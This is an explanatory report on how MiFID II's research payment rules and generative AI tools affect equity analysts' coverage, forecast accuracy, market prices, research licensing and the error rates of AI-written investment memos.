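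Harrow could instead pay somebody to write about it. Amzallag and colleagues had too little data to study research that companies pay for, so the closest large-scale example is research by AIM's nominated advisers. Fu and colleagues looked at smaller companies whose only analyst worked for their nominated adviser. After the rule, these companies' relative spreads were 0.28 narrower than those of companies with no analyst, a big difference given the AIM average of 0.71. Having an analyst seems to matter far more than who employs the analyst, since the spreads were only 0.05 narrower than those of companies whose only analyst worked elsewhere.

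These comparisons are between different companies in the same industry, and advisers may prefer to write about shares that already trade well. Fu and colleagues believe that advisers write better research because advisers know the companies closely. They also describe AIM forecasts as significantly more accurate and less scattered where the adviser publishes research, but the standard errors in their table are too large to support that. An adviser that depends on a company for its fees also has a reason to write kindly about it, and narrower spreads wouldn't reveal that bias.

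### How much lost coverage can explain

In the main estimate by Amzallag and colleagues, spreads widened by 0.73 units after January 2018, with the number of analysts' forecasts held constant. Each lost forecast was associated with a spread 0.08 units wider. If a company lost one analyst, its spread would therefore widen by roughly 0.81 units, and the lost analyst would account for only about a tenth of that. Even a tenth may be an overestimate, because investors' interest in a share both attracts analysts and narrows the spread.

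This makes sense for a company with many analysts. Amzallag and colleagues cite an estimate that, before the rule, the 15 largest investment banks sent out over 40,000 research notes a week and clients opened fewer than 5% of them. Losing the last analyst looks more serious. Companies that permanently lost all coverage had an Amihud ratio about 0.008 higher, compared with an average of 0.02. Some of these companies were probably already in decline, which may be why their analysts left.

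There is strong evidence that MiFID II reduced analyst coverage of large companies, but the evidence that this made their shares harder to trade is at best suggestive. A serious effect is more plausible for companies left with no analyst, but Fang and colleagues' estimates suggest that the rule left few companies without one. Nobody has shown that the payment rule made prices less accurate or made it harder for companies to raise money.

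## What generative AI does to analysts' reports, forecasts and market prices

Analysts with AI tools publish fuller reports sooner, but their forecasts became more accurate in some studies and less accurate in others.

### Making a report with AI in 2026

Suppose Harrow Pumps publishes its half-year results. An AI agent such as Anthropic's earnings reviewer reads the filing and the earnings call transcript, enters the new figures in the analyst's spreadsheet and flags a lower margin. Anthropic's announcement, published by Markets Media, also lists a "model builder" that creates and maintains financial models, and helper agents for narrower tasks such as choosing comparable companies. Brokers can adapt these agents to their own modelling conventions and approval procedures.

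The analyst then decides whether the lower margin will last, changes her forecast and asks for a draft. OpenAI's product can compare a company with its peers, test how revenue growth affects its valuation and turn the analysis into an editable model in the firm's template, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI started with investment banking and equity research after working with the American banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore, whose teams had the most trouble getting reliable data and producing good documents. Much of the data comes from specialists, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) names LSEG, Daloopa and PitchBook as suppliers to the AI laboratories.

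The time this saves is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (Christ, Kim and Yip, 2025) cites Citibank estimates that analysts spend up to 40% of their time collecting and analysing data by hand, and that AI could save up to a quarter of that. The saving would be at most a tenth of the working week, or half a day. The estimates date from 2024, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

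Banks stress that people remain in charge of their AI agents. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley says it will keep human oversight at all times, and that BNY gives each of its "digital employees" a human manager. The article also describes a July 2026 JPMorgan research note on eight AI agents that shift money between assets as economic conditions change. In a test on about two decades of past data, all eight beat a standard mix of shares and bonds after adjustment for risk. Such tests can overstate how well language models would perform in practice, because their training text may describe what markets did in those years.

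AIBNKO says it produces research "entirely without human intervention" and can cover an unlimited number of shares, according to eFinancialCareers. But an analyst at the broker Rothschild & Co Redburn told the same site that he spends much of his day on calls and in meetings with the companies he covers. A model can't yet replace those conversations, which analysts surveyed by Brown and colleagues valued more than company filings.

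### What happened when FactSet added AI

FactSet's AI tool, Mercury, answers questions using the company's databases and draws charts. Subscribers got it at no extra cost when it launched in December 2023, so analysts who already used FactSet gained access to AI without seeking it out. Xue and colleagues treat the launch as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some people but not others, who serve as a comparison group.

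The researchers collected 162,862 reports on American companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only those that contained a new earnings forecast and came from analyst teams that published both before and after the launch. That left 46,853 report-firm pairs (a report on three companies counts as three pairs), covering 2,443 companies and 413 teams at 21 brokers. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count the information sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Two assistants checked 198 passages and found error rates of about 3% for sources, 11% for topics and 9% for methods.

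The difference-in-differences estimates adjust for differences between analysts, companies, brokers and dates. Before the launch, a report citing FactSet used 1.7 more text sources than a similar report that didn't. The launch widened that gap by 2.3 sources.

| Content of a report | Average before the launch | Estimated addition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sources | 19.2 | 4.9 | 26% |
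| Topics | 23.7 | 5.8 | 24% |
| Analytical methods | 8.1 | 1.7 | 21% |

The number of forecasting methods rose by 27%, while the number of methods for analysing past results rose by only 11%. Reports also came out faster. The share published within three days of a company's results, which averaged 29% across the sample, rose by about 3 percentage points.

Forecasts, however, got worse relative to those of other analysts. The study measures this as

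relative accuracy = (median error of all analysts − the analyst's own error) / standard deviation of all analysts' errors

Suppose analysts typically miss Harrow's earnings by 3p, with a standard deviation of 2p, and one analyst misses by 2p. Her relative accuracy is 0.5. The launch lowered this score by 0.157 on average, and a drop of that size would raise her error from 2p to about 2.3p. Trading around the reports was also lighter than around comparable ones, by 21% of the sample average. Investors may have learned less from the reports, or may have struggled to work out what a longer report implied.

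### Too much to read

Xue and colleagues argue that Mercury gave analysts more information without giving them more time to think about it. A search for Harrow might find both a competitor's price cut and a water utility's plan to spend more on pumps. An analyst without time to work out which matters more may put both in the report and forecast a number in between. After Mercury's launch, reports citing FactSet contained more conflicting signals, and reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts.

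If this explanation is right, relative accuracy should have fallen most among the busiest analysts. The table shows how it changed for analysts with heavier and lighter workloads.

| Measure of workload | Heavier | Lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies followed | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Size of team (smaller means heavier) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Forecasts for two or more companies revised on the same day | −0.205 | −0.066 |

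All three differences are in the same direction, and none of the changes under lighter workloads is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the evidence that the two columns differ is weaker than it looks. Only the difference for companies followed is significant at the usual 5% level, and only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in the expected direction. None of the three would be significant at that level in a two-sided test.

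To check whether the information itself had deteriorated, Xue and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict earnings. They gave it the signals in each report, the company's past accounts and the recent consensus. Its typical error was about 14% smaller than the analysts', and its accuracy did not fall for FactSet reports after the launch, even where the analysts had heavy workloads. They conclude that the information was still good but people had trouble processing it.

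This test has two weaknesses. If the program relied mainly on the consensus, it could stay accurate even if the information in FactSet reports had become useless. It also learned from reports across the whole period, including some later than those it was predicting. Another test avoids the first problem by checking whether the signals in the reports still predicted the direction of earnings, and they did. The overload explanation is therefore plausible. It also matches the CFA Institute's view that AI makes signals easy to find, so the scarce skill becomes telling which are real.

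The study's data don't show which analysts used AI. A report that cites FactSet may have been written without Mercury, and an analyst who cites only Bloomberg may use ChatGPT. Such errors, if random, would make the estimates too small. A bigger concern is that the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. If analysts began using FactSet for their more complicated reports, those reports would have had more sources and worse forecasts even without AI. The same test on reports citing other data services found no change, so an industry-wide trend is an unlikely explanation, but analysts may still have changed what they used FactSet for.

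The accuracy measure is also relative. If ChatGPT made everyone else's forecasts better, FactSet users could fall behind without getting worse.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT for a month. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies and could still use ChatGPT. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts, and their accuracy fell. These effects were stronger among analysts who had a technical background or whose earlier reports looked AI-assisted, which is good evidence that the ban caused them, rather than something else that affected Italian analysts that month.

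Xue and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the kind of tool. ChatGPT in 2023 mostly saved analysts time on routine work such as summarising, so losing it left them with less attention to spare. Mercury gave them more material, which took up attention. This explanation is reasonable, but neither study measured attention directly, and the studies differ in country, year and length. People who suddenly lose a tool may also do worse than if they had never had it, because their routines depend on it. The ban's effect may therefore be larger than the improvement ChatGPT had made to forecasts.

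Evidence from banks' spending on AI is more favourable to the technology. Shanthikumar and Yoo, in *Beyond Automation*, find that analysts at investment banks that invest in AI publish forecasts sooner after annual reports. The link became stronger once companies had to file in a format that software can read, as would be expected if the banks use AI to read the reports. Christ and colleagues describe earlier work by the same pair, in which heavier investment was associated with more accurate forecasts and analysts with weak records gained most. Banks that can afford AI specialists may be better at research for other reasons, but that would not easily explain why the link became stronger after the filing format changed.

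### What analysts use it for

The most detailed survey of sell-side analysts, first circulated in 2024, found that they used AI cautiously. Christ and colleagues surveyed 190 analysts at 140 firms and interviewed more than a dozen. Of those surveyed, 58% used AI at least "a little", but the average answer was only 1.77 on a scale from 1 ("none at all") to 5 ("a great deal").

| Answer | Analysts who gave it, out of 190 |
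|---|---|
| Use AI to summarise text | 56 |
| Use AI to collect text, images or audio | 37 |
| Use AI to draft client reports or memos | 13 |
| Say AI reduces the work or cost of analysis | 63 |
| Say AI makes analysis more timely | 48 |
| Say AI makes forecasts more accurate | 17 |
| Worry about accuracy or bias | 105 |

Analysts were much more likely to say AI saved them work than that it improved their forecasts, which matches the FactSet results. Fewer than 3% used it mainly to make independent forecasts. They may have been too cautious. Christ and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev in which GPT-4 read accounts with the company's name removed and correctly predicted 60% of the following year's earnings changes, against 53% for the analyst consensus. But interviewees had seen AI summarise documents wrongly, and an analyst who publishes such a mistake risks her reputation.

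Those figures are now a poor guide to how many people use AI. Risk.net's *Everything, everywhere* reports that research is the most common use of AI in banks' trading and sales divisions. *Broker Research Licensing Emerges as AI's Biggest Buy-Side Bottleneck* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that 77% of large asset managers have deployed generative AI, but that licences often stop them from feeding brokers' research into it.

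AI also competes with analysts for readers. In a survey described in Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026), 46% of institutional investors said they were more likely to skip results calls and read AI summaries instead. Four in ten trusted such summaries as much as those from the sell side. A broker's report on Harrow that mainly repeats the results now competes with AI summaries that cost almost nothing.

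### Whether prices become more accurate

Researchers can't see which investors use AI, so Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, studied ChatGPT outages, whose timing should have little to do with news about any one company. Trading volume fell during outages by roughly 10% of its average level, according to Singapore Management University, where Lin works. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news and for those with many short-term institutional shareholders. This is strong evidence that investors use ChatGPT to interpret news, though some may have traded later in the day instead.

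Share prices also fluctuated less during the outages and reacted less to each trade, which suggests that fewer well-informed people were trading. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. This effect matters more for the economy than short-term changes in price fluctuations, but it is harder to establish because an outage alone is too short to show it.

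*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, an unpublished study, uses the same outages for a more direct test of how quickly prices absorb news. Its measure is the variance ratio, which for two periods is

VR = Var(*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁) / (2 × Var(*r*ₜ)) = 1 + *ρ*

where *r* is the share's return and *ρ* is the correlation between one period's return and the next. If Harrow's price takes in bad news at once, the next move is as likely to be up as down, *ρ* is zero and the ratio is 1. If the price keeps falling for several periods, *ρ* is positive and the ratio exceeds 1. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that ratios rose during outages and interprets this as slower adjustment. That reading holds if the ratio was already at least 1. A ratio below 1 means that prices overshoot and then reverse, in which case a small rise would be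 an improvement.

The same study finds that prices became more efficient for the companies most exposed to ChatGPT after its launch, but the gains peaked after about 10.5 months. Its explanation is that AI brings more information into trading but also makes investors' errors more alike. Shared errors matter because, as *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) points out, small investors' mistakes tend to cancel out only while they are independent. The peak would fall in autumn 2023, before Mercury existed and several generations of models ago, so it is weak evidence about AI's effect on prices today.

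In simulations reported in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices tracked a share's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But random traders are easy to improve on, and the gain depends on the models having accurate information.

Bid-ask spreads widened during Italy's ChatGPT ban, which the outage results don't obviously predict. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier version of the study by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found the largest effect at companies with few analysts, institutional investors or foreign shareholders. If the ban had only removed well-informed traders, spreads should have narrowed, because dealers would have faced less risk. Spreads may have widened because a month without ChatGPT made public filings harder for ordinary investors to digest, which gave the remaining specialists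 a bigger advantage.

If that is right, AI is most useful at companies that few analysts follow. The evidence that AI makes prices more accurate is already stronger than the evidence that separate payment for research made them less accurate, because outages and a sudden ban are cleaner tests than a rule that took effect alongside new trading rules. But the outages and the ban only show what happens when people lose AI for a while, not how prices behave once everyone has it.

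### Job cuts in research departments

In early November 2026, the German bank Berenberg cut about 30 of the roughly 100 jobs in its equity research team, according to *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity research* (Butcher, 2026). *Investment Research* (Ghose, 2026) also puts the cut at 30%. A spokesperson told Butcher that Berenberg was integrating AI into its research and adjusting its "team structures to reflect this technological evolution", but did not say that AI now does the work of the people who left.

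Banks may have other reasons for cutting jobs. Analyst numbers at the world's largest banks had already fallen by more than 30% in the decade before 2025, according to McGraw Hill's *Career Outlook for Equity Analysts* (2025), mostly before generative AI could have replaced anyone. British law also gave employers a reason to act before the end of 2026, because compensation for unfair dismissal is capped at about £124,000 until January 2027, when it becomes unlimited. Lawyers reported a sharp increase in financial job cuts before the deadline, according to Butcher's *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas*. A bank that wants to cut costs may also prefer to talk about technology rather than falling research income.

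Larger announcements of job cuts provide little information about analysts. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Barclays tied 5,000 job cuts to AI in October 2026, but that 60% of them were in support functions, including software development. It also cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that employers mentioned AI in 21% of the job cuts announced up to September. These figures rely on employers' explanations, so they can't distinguish cuts caused by AI from cuts merely attributed to it.

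The best evidence on how automation affects analysts' careers predates ChatGPT. Grennan and Michaely (2021) compared analysts by how much data existed about the shares they covered. Analysts with data-rich companies were more likely to move towards work that depends on personal contact, drop those companies or leave the profession. Those who left were disproportionately the more accurate forecasters, and they took jobs outside research. People with strong analytical skills can presumably find other work more easily, so a broker that lets staff leave on their own may lose its best forecasters first, which it can avoid by choosing whom to dismiss.

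### Separate payment and AI compared

| | Separate payment, from 2018 | Generative AI, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change | Managers had to pay for research separately | Collecting data and drafting became cheaper |
| Number of analysts | Fell by about 6% to 15% per company | Some job cuts, with AI's share unknown |
| Content of research | About 12% more items forecast besides earnings | 21% to 26% more sources, topics and methods |
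| Speed | Slower after results | Faster after results |
| Accuracy of individual forecasts | Improved | Worse than rivals' for busy FactSet users, but also worse in Italy without ChatGPT |
| Prices | No clear effect on accuracy | Probably more accurate, at least at first |

The accuracy results use different scales. Fang and colleagues measured errors as a percentage of reported earnings, whereas the FactSet study measures an analyst's accuracy relative to rivals who follow the same company. If every analyst adopted AI and improved equally, the FactSet measure would not change. The results therefore can't show whether AI has undone the improvement that followed the payment rule.

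These findings suggest that accuracy depends partly on how much attention an analyst can give each company. FactSet users who covered many companies did worse, and the improvement after 2018 would fit the same pattern if analysts were covering fewer companies. But the evidence on whether they were is mixed, and stronger competition for clients could explain the improvement instead. If it does, there is less reason to expect the same gain from AI, because AI does not by itself make clients more selective.

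The two changes can also combine when a broker whose research income has fallen cuts staff and relies on AI to maintain its coverage. Berenberg has promised clients the same comprehensive service from a much smaller team. If a team of 100 analysts who each follow 14 companies is cut to 70, the remaining analysts have to follow 20 each. To keep their workloads from rising, AI would have to save 30% of the time each company takes. Citibank's 2024 estimate implies a saving of at most 10%. Unless today's tools save far more than that, the remaining analysts will have the heavy workloads under which FactSet users' forecasts got worse.

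## How budgets and licences decide which AI analysis gets made

Managers can charge clients for outside research, but they have to pay for their own software. AI tools can look like either. Suppose the manager of the €500 million pension fund in the earlier example wants an AI service that costs €40,000 a year. If the service counts as research, the pension fund can pay for it through commissions. If it counts as software, the manager pays for it out of its own fee and has more reason to ask whether it is worth the price.

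### Whether client money can buy AI

The FCA defines research by its content. The material must concern investments, the companies that issue them, or a closely related industry. It must also either suggest an investment strategy and give a "substantiated opinion" on value, or contain analysis and original insights and reach conclusions that could help a manager decide. The definition doesn't require a human author. A broker's report on Harrow Pumps could qualify even if a model drafted every word, provided it gives reasons for its price target. A model's summary of Harrow's annual report probably wouldn't, because it offers neither an opinion on value nor an original insight.

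The British definition follows an EU one. ESMA took a similar approach to macro-economic analysis when it said that whether clients could pay for it depends on its nature and content (Better Regulation, *Macro-economic analysis*, 2018).

*COBS 2.3B Inducements and research*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, lists things that do not count as research, including price feeds that nobody has analysed, subscriptions for publications, and order management systems. Client money can buy only third-party research, so an investment manager probably has to use its own money to pay for the tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies usually charge) that its in-house analysts use.

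A manager could reply that a model's answer is analysis from an outside supplier. This argument is weak for a general-purpose model, because its supplier had no view on Harrow until the analyst asked and charges the same rate for a valuation as for a letter to clients. It is stronger for a specialist service that publishes its own forecasts for Harrow and sells them to many managers.

American rules are broader. Under guidance from the SEC (2006), managers may spend commissions on material that expresses "reasoning or knowledge", including a synthesis of other people's research. Market data and portfolio analysis software can also qualify, but computers, internet service and research salaries can't. If a product has several uses, the manager must divide its cost among them. An American manager who uses the €40,000 service 60% of the time to analyse companies and 40% to write to clients could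 charge €24,000 to commissions and would pay the other €16,000 itself.

Neither the FCA's list nor the American guidance mentions generative AI, so most entries in this table are inferences from the general rules.

| Purchase | UK joint payment | US commissions |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written broker report with a reasoned view on Harrow | Probably | Probably |
| AI summary of several brokers' reports, from an outside vendor | Doubtful, unless it adds original insight | Probably |
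| Unanalysed price data | No | Possibly |
| General-purpose AI subscription | Probably not | At most, the share used for research |
| Tokens for the manager's own research agent | Probably not | Unclear |
| In-house analyst's salary | No | No |

The EU also allows joint payment only for third-party research. The amended directive from the European Parliament and Council excludes trading commentary but does not mention AI tools. A-Team Insight's *MiFID II Research Reforms Put Joint Payments Back on the Buy-Side Agenda* says that such tools make research, data and technology harder to tell apart, and that firms have to decide for themselves which category each product belongs in.

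The SEC allowed data because it thought that excluding it might lead sellers to add something trivial to make their products look like analysis. Sellers could do this under the British rule, which excludes price feeds unless someone has analysed them to reach "meaningful conclusions". Adding commentary used to take an analyst's time, but a language model can now attach a comment to every price at almost no cost.

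Managers have tested the limits of what counts as research before. In 1986 the SEC suggested that they could charge clients for part of the cost of computers that received research. In 1998 its inspectors reported that 28% of the managers they examined had at least one arrangement outside the rules. Items charged as research included rent and carpeting. In 2006 the SEC excluded computers altogether. Buying AI tokens is more like buying computing power than buying a report, so the 2006 exclusion gives regulators a precedent for treating tokens as an overhead.

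AI competes with research for money, whoever pays. Integrity Research's trade analysis, *Navigating the AI Era*, describes research budgets as flat, with AI tokens and data feeds taking a share. Data is also getting more expensive. According to WatersTechnology's *Market data cost increases slow, but prices still outmatch budgets*, global market data revenues passed $50 billion in 2025 after growing by more than 40% in five years, or about 7% a year. Integrity Research expects managers to merge their broker and data budgets within two years. A British manager who pays jointly could plan from a merged budget, but would still have to separate out the items that clients may not fund.

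### Why permission to read doesn't include permission to load

A manager that has paid for a report may still lack a machine-reading licence, which is permission to feed a provider's research into an AI system. Chepkova explains that brokers designed their research for people to read as PDFs or on the broker's website. Suppose a broker sets the price of its report on Harrow for three portfolio managers to read. If their firm loads the report into a company-wide AI system, 400 employees can query it. They can combine it with rival reports, ask the model questions they would once have put to the analyst, and perhaps keep using the text after the subscription ends.

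Brokers argue that an existing commission relationship doesn't automatically give a manager the right to load their reports into AI tools. Contracts can also limit access to named people, offices or delivery channels, according to AllMind's *Broker Research Licensing for AI*, a vendor's guide. A manager might therefore have the right to load a report that arrives through a data feed but not the same report sent by email. AI companies often promise not to train their models on customers' data, but that promise doesn't change the manager's contract with the broker.

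To charge for machine reading, a provider needs to measure it. The provider can divide its reports into labelled passages. When a manager's AI agent searches for information on Harrow's margins, the system sends the relevant passages to the model and records which ones it sent. Integrity Research describes providers that track which queries retrieved their work, whether the model's answer cited it, and whether a person then opened the original.

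These records are an imperfect guide to value, because a passage can influence an answer that doesn't cite it, and a model can cite a passage that added nothing to the answer. The records can also reveal what a client is thinking. If a manager's agent asks eleven questions about Harrow's pension deficit, a broker that also trades Harrow's shares might guess that a large order is coming. Managers therefore have good reason to insist that brokers receive only delayed or aggregated records.

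In July 2026, Substantive Research (2026) and Aiera, a company that delivers financial content to AI systems, published a survey of 35 of the largest asset managers.

| Answer | Share | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Have deployed generative AI across the organisation | 77% | 27 |
| Name licensing restrictions as a barrier to direct research and data feeds | 69% | 24 |
| Name compliance and control of who may see what | 54% | 19 |
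| Name broker research among the most valuable feeds | 77% | 27 |
| Name transcripts of results calls | 57% | 20 |
| Name market data | 42% | 15 |

Licensing was the most common barrier, but the question was about feeds of research and data, so licensing may not be the main obstacle to using AI in general. Even a random sample of 35 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on the 69% figure. Both firms sell in this market, and Aiera would gain from wider use of machine-readable content. A-Team Insight's *Broker Licensing Agreements Under Scrutiny* reports that Substantive Research belongs to Euronext, a stock exchange operator that also owns a business managing research commissions. The survey is good evidence that licensing is a common problem for large managers, but weaker evidence of how it ranks against other problems.

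Prices for machine reading of research are still unsettled. Mike Carrodus of Substantive Research told A-Team Insight that brokers may include a feed in what their most valued clients already pay, while other managers are negotiating. In The TRADE's *Buy-side GenAI adoption hindered by broker research licensing restrictions despite 77% uptake*, he says those other managers could face "a hefty price" for feeds. Managers are counting on brokers to fear exclusion from their AI systems, but many brokers are reluctant to concede after MiFID II pushed research prices down for years.

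The ten largest brokers already receive 55.1% of research budgets. If a manager with a fixed budget of €1 million spends it in the same proportions, isn't a valued client of any of those brokers, and is charged 10% more by each for machine reading, the manager pays them an extra €55,100. That reduces the money left for all other providers by 12%, from €449,000 to €393,900. Integrity Research's *Main Barrier to AI Content Integration for Buy-Side is Broker Licensing Issues* argues that second- and third-tier brokers are the most exposed, because they can't demand high licence fees or easily afford to give machine access away. It also warns that managers may turn to other sources if brokers hold out for too long.

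### Whether cheaper analysis restores coverage

In the earlier example, a broker stopped covering a small company in Milan because coverage cost €25,000 and five clients paid €4,500 each, or €22,500 in total. Suppose AI cuts that cost to €15,000, but somebody has to check the results.

| Invented annual figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research and writing | €25,000 | €15,000 |
| Extra checking | None | €4,000 |
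| Total cost | €25,000 | €19,000 |
| Revenue from five clients | €22,500 | €22,500 |
| Profit or loss | −€2,500 | +€3,500 |

Coverage pays again, and the broker could bring back its analyst. With *n* clients who each pay *p*, it pays whenever

*n* × *p* ≥ *d* + *v*

where *d* is the cost of research and writing and *v* is the cost of checking. In this example, checking can cost up to €7,500 before the broker loses money. Integrity Research says that sell-side analysts spend about a third of their working hours managing and reviewing AI, though it gives no source. If checking made up a third of the total cost, the total would be €22,500 and the broker would only break even.

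The restored coverage could also be lost for other reasons. If one client leaves, revenue drops to €18,000, which is too little to cover the cost. A second broker with the same tools might start covering the company, and competition could push the price down to €3,800 per client. At that price, a broker serving all five clients only breaks even. AI companies may raise their prices too. Integrity Research expects the cost of running advanced models to approach that of employing people as early discounts end.

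The calculation also assumes that five managers want research on this company. According to Integrity Research, investment teams use the time AI saves to study the companies they already follow more closely, rather than to follow more companies. If so, cheap analysis would do more for a small company that managers already own than for one they have never considered.

### When clients stop paying the source

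The five managers could use the same technology themselves. Suppose each can produce an adequate analysis of the Milan company from public documents for €2,000 a year, including checking. The first manager to do so saves €2,500 a year but leaves the broker with €18,000 of revenue and €19,000 of costs. The broker then stops covering the company, so the other four managers have to produce their own analysis too. Together the five now spend €10,000 a year instead of €22,500.

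Some of that saving is a real gain, since fewer resources go into summarising the same accounts. But suppose €6,000 of the broker's €15,000 paid for original work, such as visiting the factory and ringing customers. AI makes this work only slightly cheaper, and the managers' models can't reproduce it from public documents. Clients had been buying it in a package with routine analysis, so when they replace the routine part, the original part loses its funding too.

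The managers could avoid this by paying only for the original work. That work would cost €7,000, including €1,000 of checking, or €1,400 per manager. Each manager's total spending would then be €3,400, less than the €4,500 it paid before. A machine-reading licence could be a practical way to collect the €1,400, because the managers' models would use the broker's findings and do the routine work themselves.

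Each manager would still prefer the others to pay. When the broker's analyst asks a good question on a results call, the answer goes into a transcript that every investor can analyse with a model, so a manager who has never paid the broker benefits as much as one who has. If the only analyst covering the company leaves, that question may not be asked. Transcripts were the second most popular feed in the survey, but their value depends partly on analysts paid for by someone else.

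More hopefully, original findings may be the main thing brokers have left to sell once every manager can generate a competent summary. Integrity Research expects large brokers with distinctive content to gain at the expense of those that sell routine analysis. It also reports that corporate access, in which brokers arrange meetings between investors and executives, is growing by 10% to 15% a year. Corporate access is one of the services AI is least able to replace, but British managers must pay for it from their own revenue. They can't use client money, although several of them or their representatives asked the FCA to allow it. American managers can use commissions to pay for meetings at which executives report on their company's performance.

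### Payment rules with costly and cheap analysis

Joint payment could slow the move to in-house AI. A manager that pays for research with its own money, as most British managers have done since 2018, saves €2,500 by replacing the broker's €4,500 report with its own €2,000 analysis. Under joint payment, the client pays for the report but the manager would have to pay for the in-house analysis, so the manager has a reason to keep buying the report. The client then pays more than twice what the in-house analysis would cost, but the broker can still afford to visit the factory.

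The table shows what this implies when managers who pay separately for research use their own money. The two rows for costly analysis draw partly on evidence from before and after 2018, while the rows for cheap analysis are predictions.

| Payment and cost | Coverage | Quality | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, costly | Heavy for large companies, thin for small ones | Uneven, because weak reports still earn money | Some funding for specialist work |
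| Separate, costly | Fewer analysts | More accurate individual forecasts | Uncertain, because managers may drop specialists |
| Joint, cheap | Widest, including more small companies | Most uneven, with little pressure to reject poor reports | Funding continues, but more routine reports compete for it |
| Separate, cheap | Wide inside managers' firms, narrower at brokers | Managers have a reason to check, but outsiders can't see the work | Most at risk, because managers save by dropping brokers |

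The evidence is strongest for the table's row on separate payment when analysis was costly. ESMA's *SMSG advice on Research provisions* (2025) summarises academic studies that support it. The predictions about originality are the least certain, because the studies mostly measured coverage and accuracy.

If the predictions are right, the same rule could have opposite effects at different times. Having to pay for reports gave managers a reason to drop weak ones when they had no cheap alternative. Once a cheap alternative exists, it may lead them to drop good reports as well. How many good reports they drop depends on how much they value what a model can't find in public documents, and nobody can infer that from the 2018 experience.

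A useful test would compare managers that switch to joint payment with similar ones that keep using their own money, and measure how much each group spends on research containing new information. The comparison could mislead, because the smaller managers that have already switched were under severe pressure on profits, according to Integrity Research, and might cut specialist research under any payment system. ESMA's 2028 report doesn't have to examine originality or AI separately.

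### Judging AI research in the annual review

Neither the European Commission nor the FCA sets separate criteria for AI-written research in the annual assessment, so managers have to judge it by the same standards as a human analyst's work.

ESMA may publish guidelines on how to conduct the EU assessment. It dropped its plan to require managers to compare providers, which AFME, a banking association, had opposed. A manager can still do so voluntarily, and AI is an obvious alternative to include in the comparison. If a model can produce something as useful as the broker's report from Harrow's public filings alone, the manager should ask what the broker adds.

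Many managers now rely on broker votes, in which their staff score each research provider. Integrity Research thinks these scores give too much weight to how often the manager and provider are in contact, and too little to whether the research affected a decision. Counting how often AI agents read the research could make the problem worse, because an agent can retrieve the same passage a hundred times in an afternoon.

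An asset manager could estimate what a broker's research contributes by testing a model's answers with and without it. The firm would save 50 questions that its staff asked during the year, along with the documents available at the time. A model would answer each question twice, once with the broker's reports and once without. A portfolio manager who didn't know which answer was which would then say whether the difference would have changed her decision. The number of changed decisions, say two out of 50, would be a rough measure of what the reports contributed. The test has to be run soon after the questions arise, because a newer model's training data might include what happened next. It also leaves out anything useful that the analyst said on the telephone.

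Forecast records are more objective, but judging them takes a lot of data. Suppose a provider's forecasts beat those of the manager's own model 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from luck at the usual 5% significance level, the manager would need about 780 independent forecasts, or about 190 if the provider's forecasts won 60% of the time. Forecasts for companies in the same industry tend to be wrong together, which raises the number needed. Unlike a large bank, a specialist who covers 15 companies can't supply that many in a year.

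For the specialist, the manager could count the factual claims in a sample of reports that don't appear in public documents, then check later how many were true. If an analyst rings Harrow's customers and learns that two water utilities are delaying their orders, the manager can check this against Harrow's next results. The method is slow and depends on judgement, but it rewards original work, which a forecast record may not.

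## Errors and bias in machine-written analysis, and the cost of checking

AI-written analysis gets most facts right, but each report contains so many facts that a large share of reports contain an error. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 large American companies, covering every quarter from 2023 to 2025. The agents worked only from each quarter's official documents, without web searches, share prices or other analysts' reports, and were told not to give ratings or price targets.

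OpenAI's Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two agents used the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash. Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the documents the agent had used. A claim counted as an error only if the documents directly contradicted it.

### Few wrong claims, many flawed memos

If each of a memo's *n* claims had the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be

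P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Claude, *p* is 1.28% and *n* averages 49.8, so P is 1 − 0.9872^49.8, or about 47%. The last column of the table gives P for each agent.

| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos with an error | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% |
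| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% |

The formula predicts too many flawed memos because errors cluster in the same memos. Codex's 402 errors fell in only 133 memos, an average of about three each, so a reader who finds one error in a Codex memo can expect about two more. Twenty-five of its memos had six or more. The other agents averaged about one and a half errors per flawed memo.

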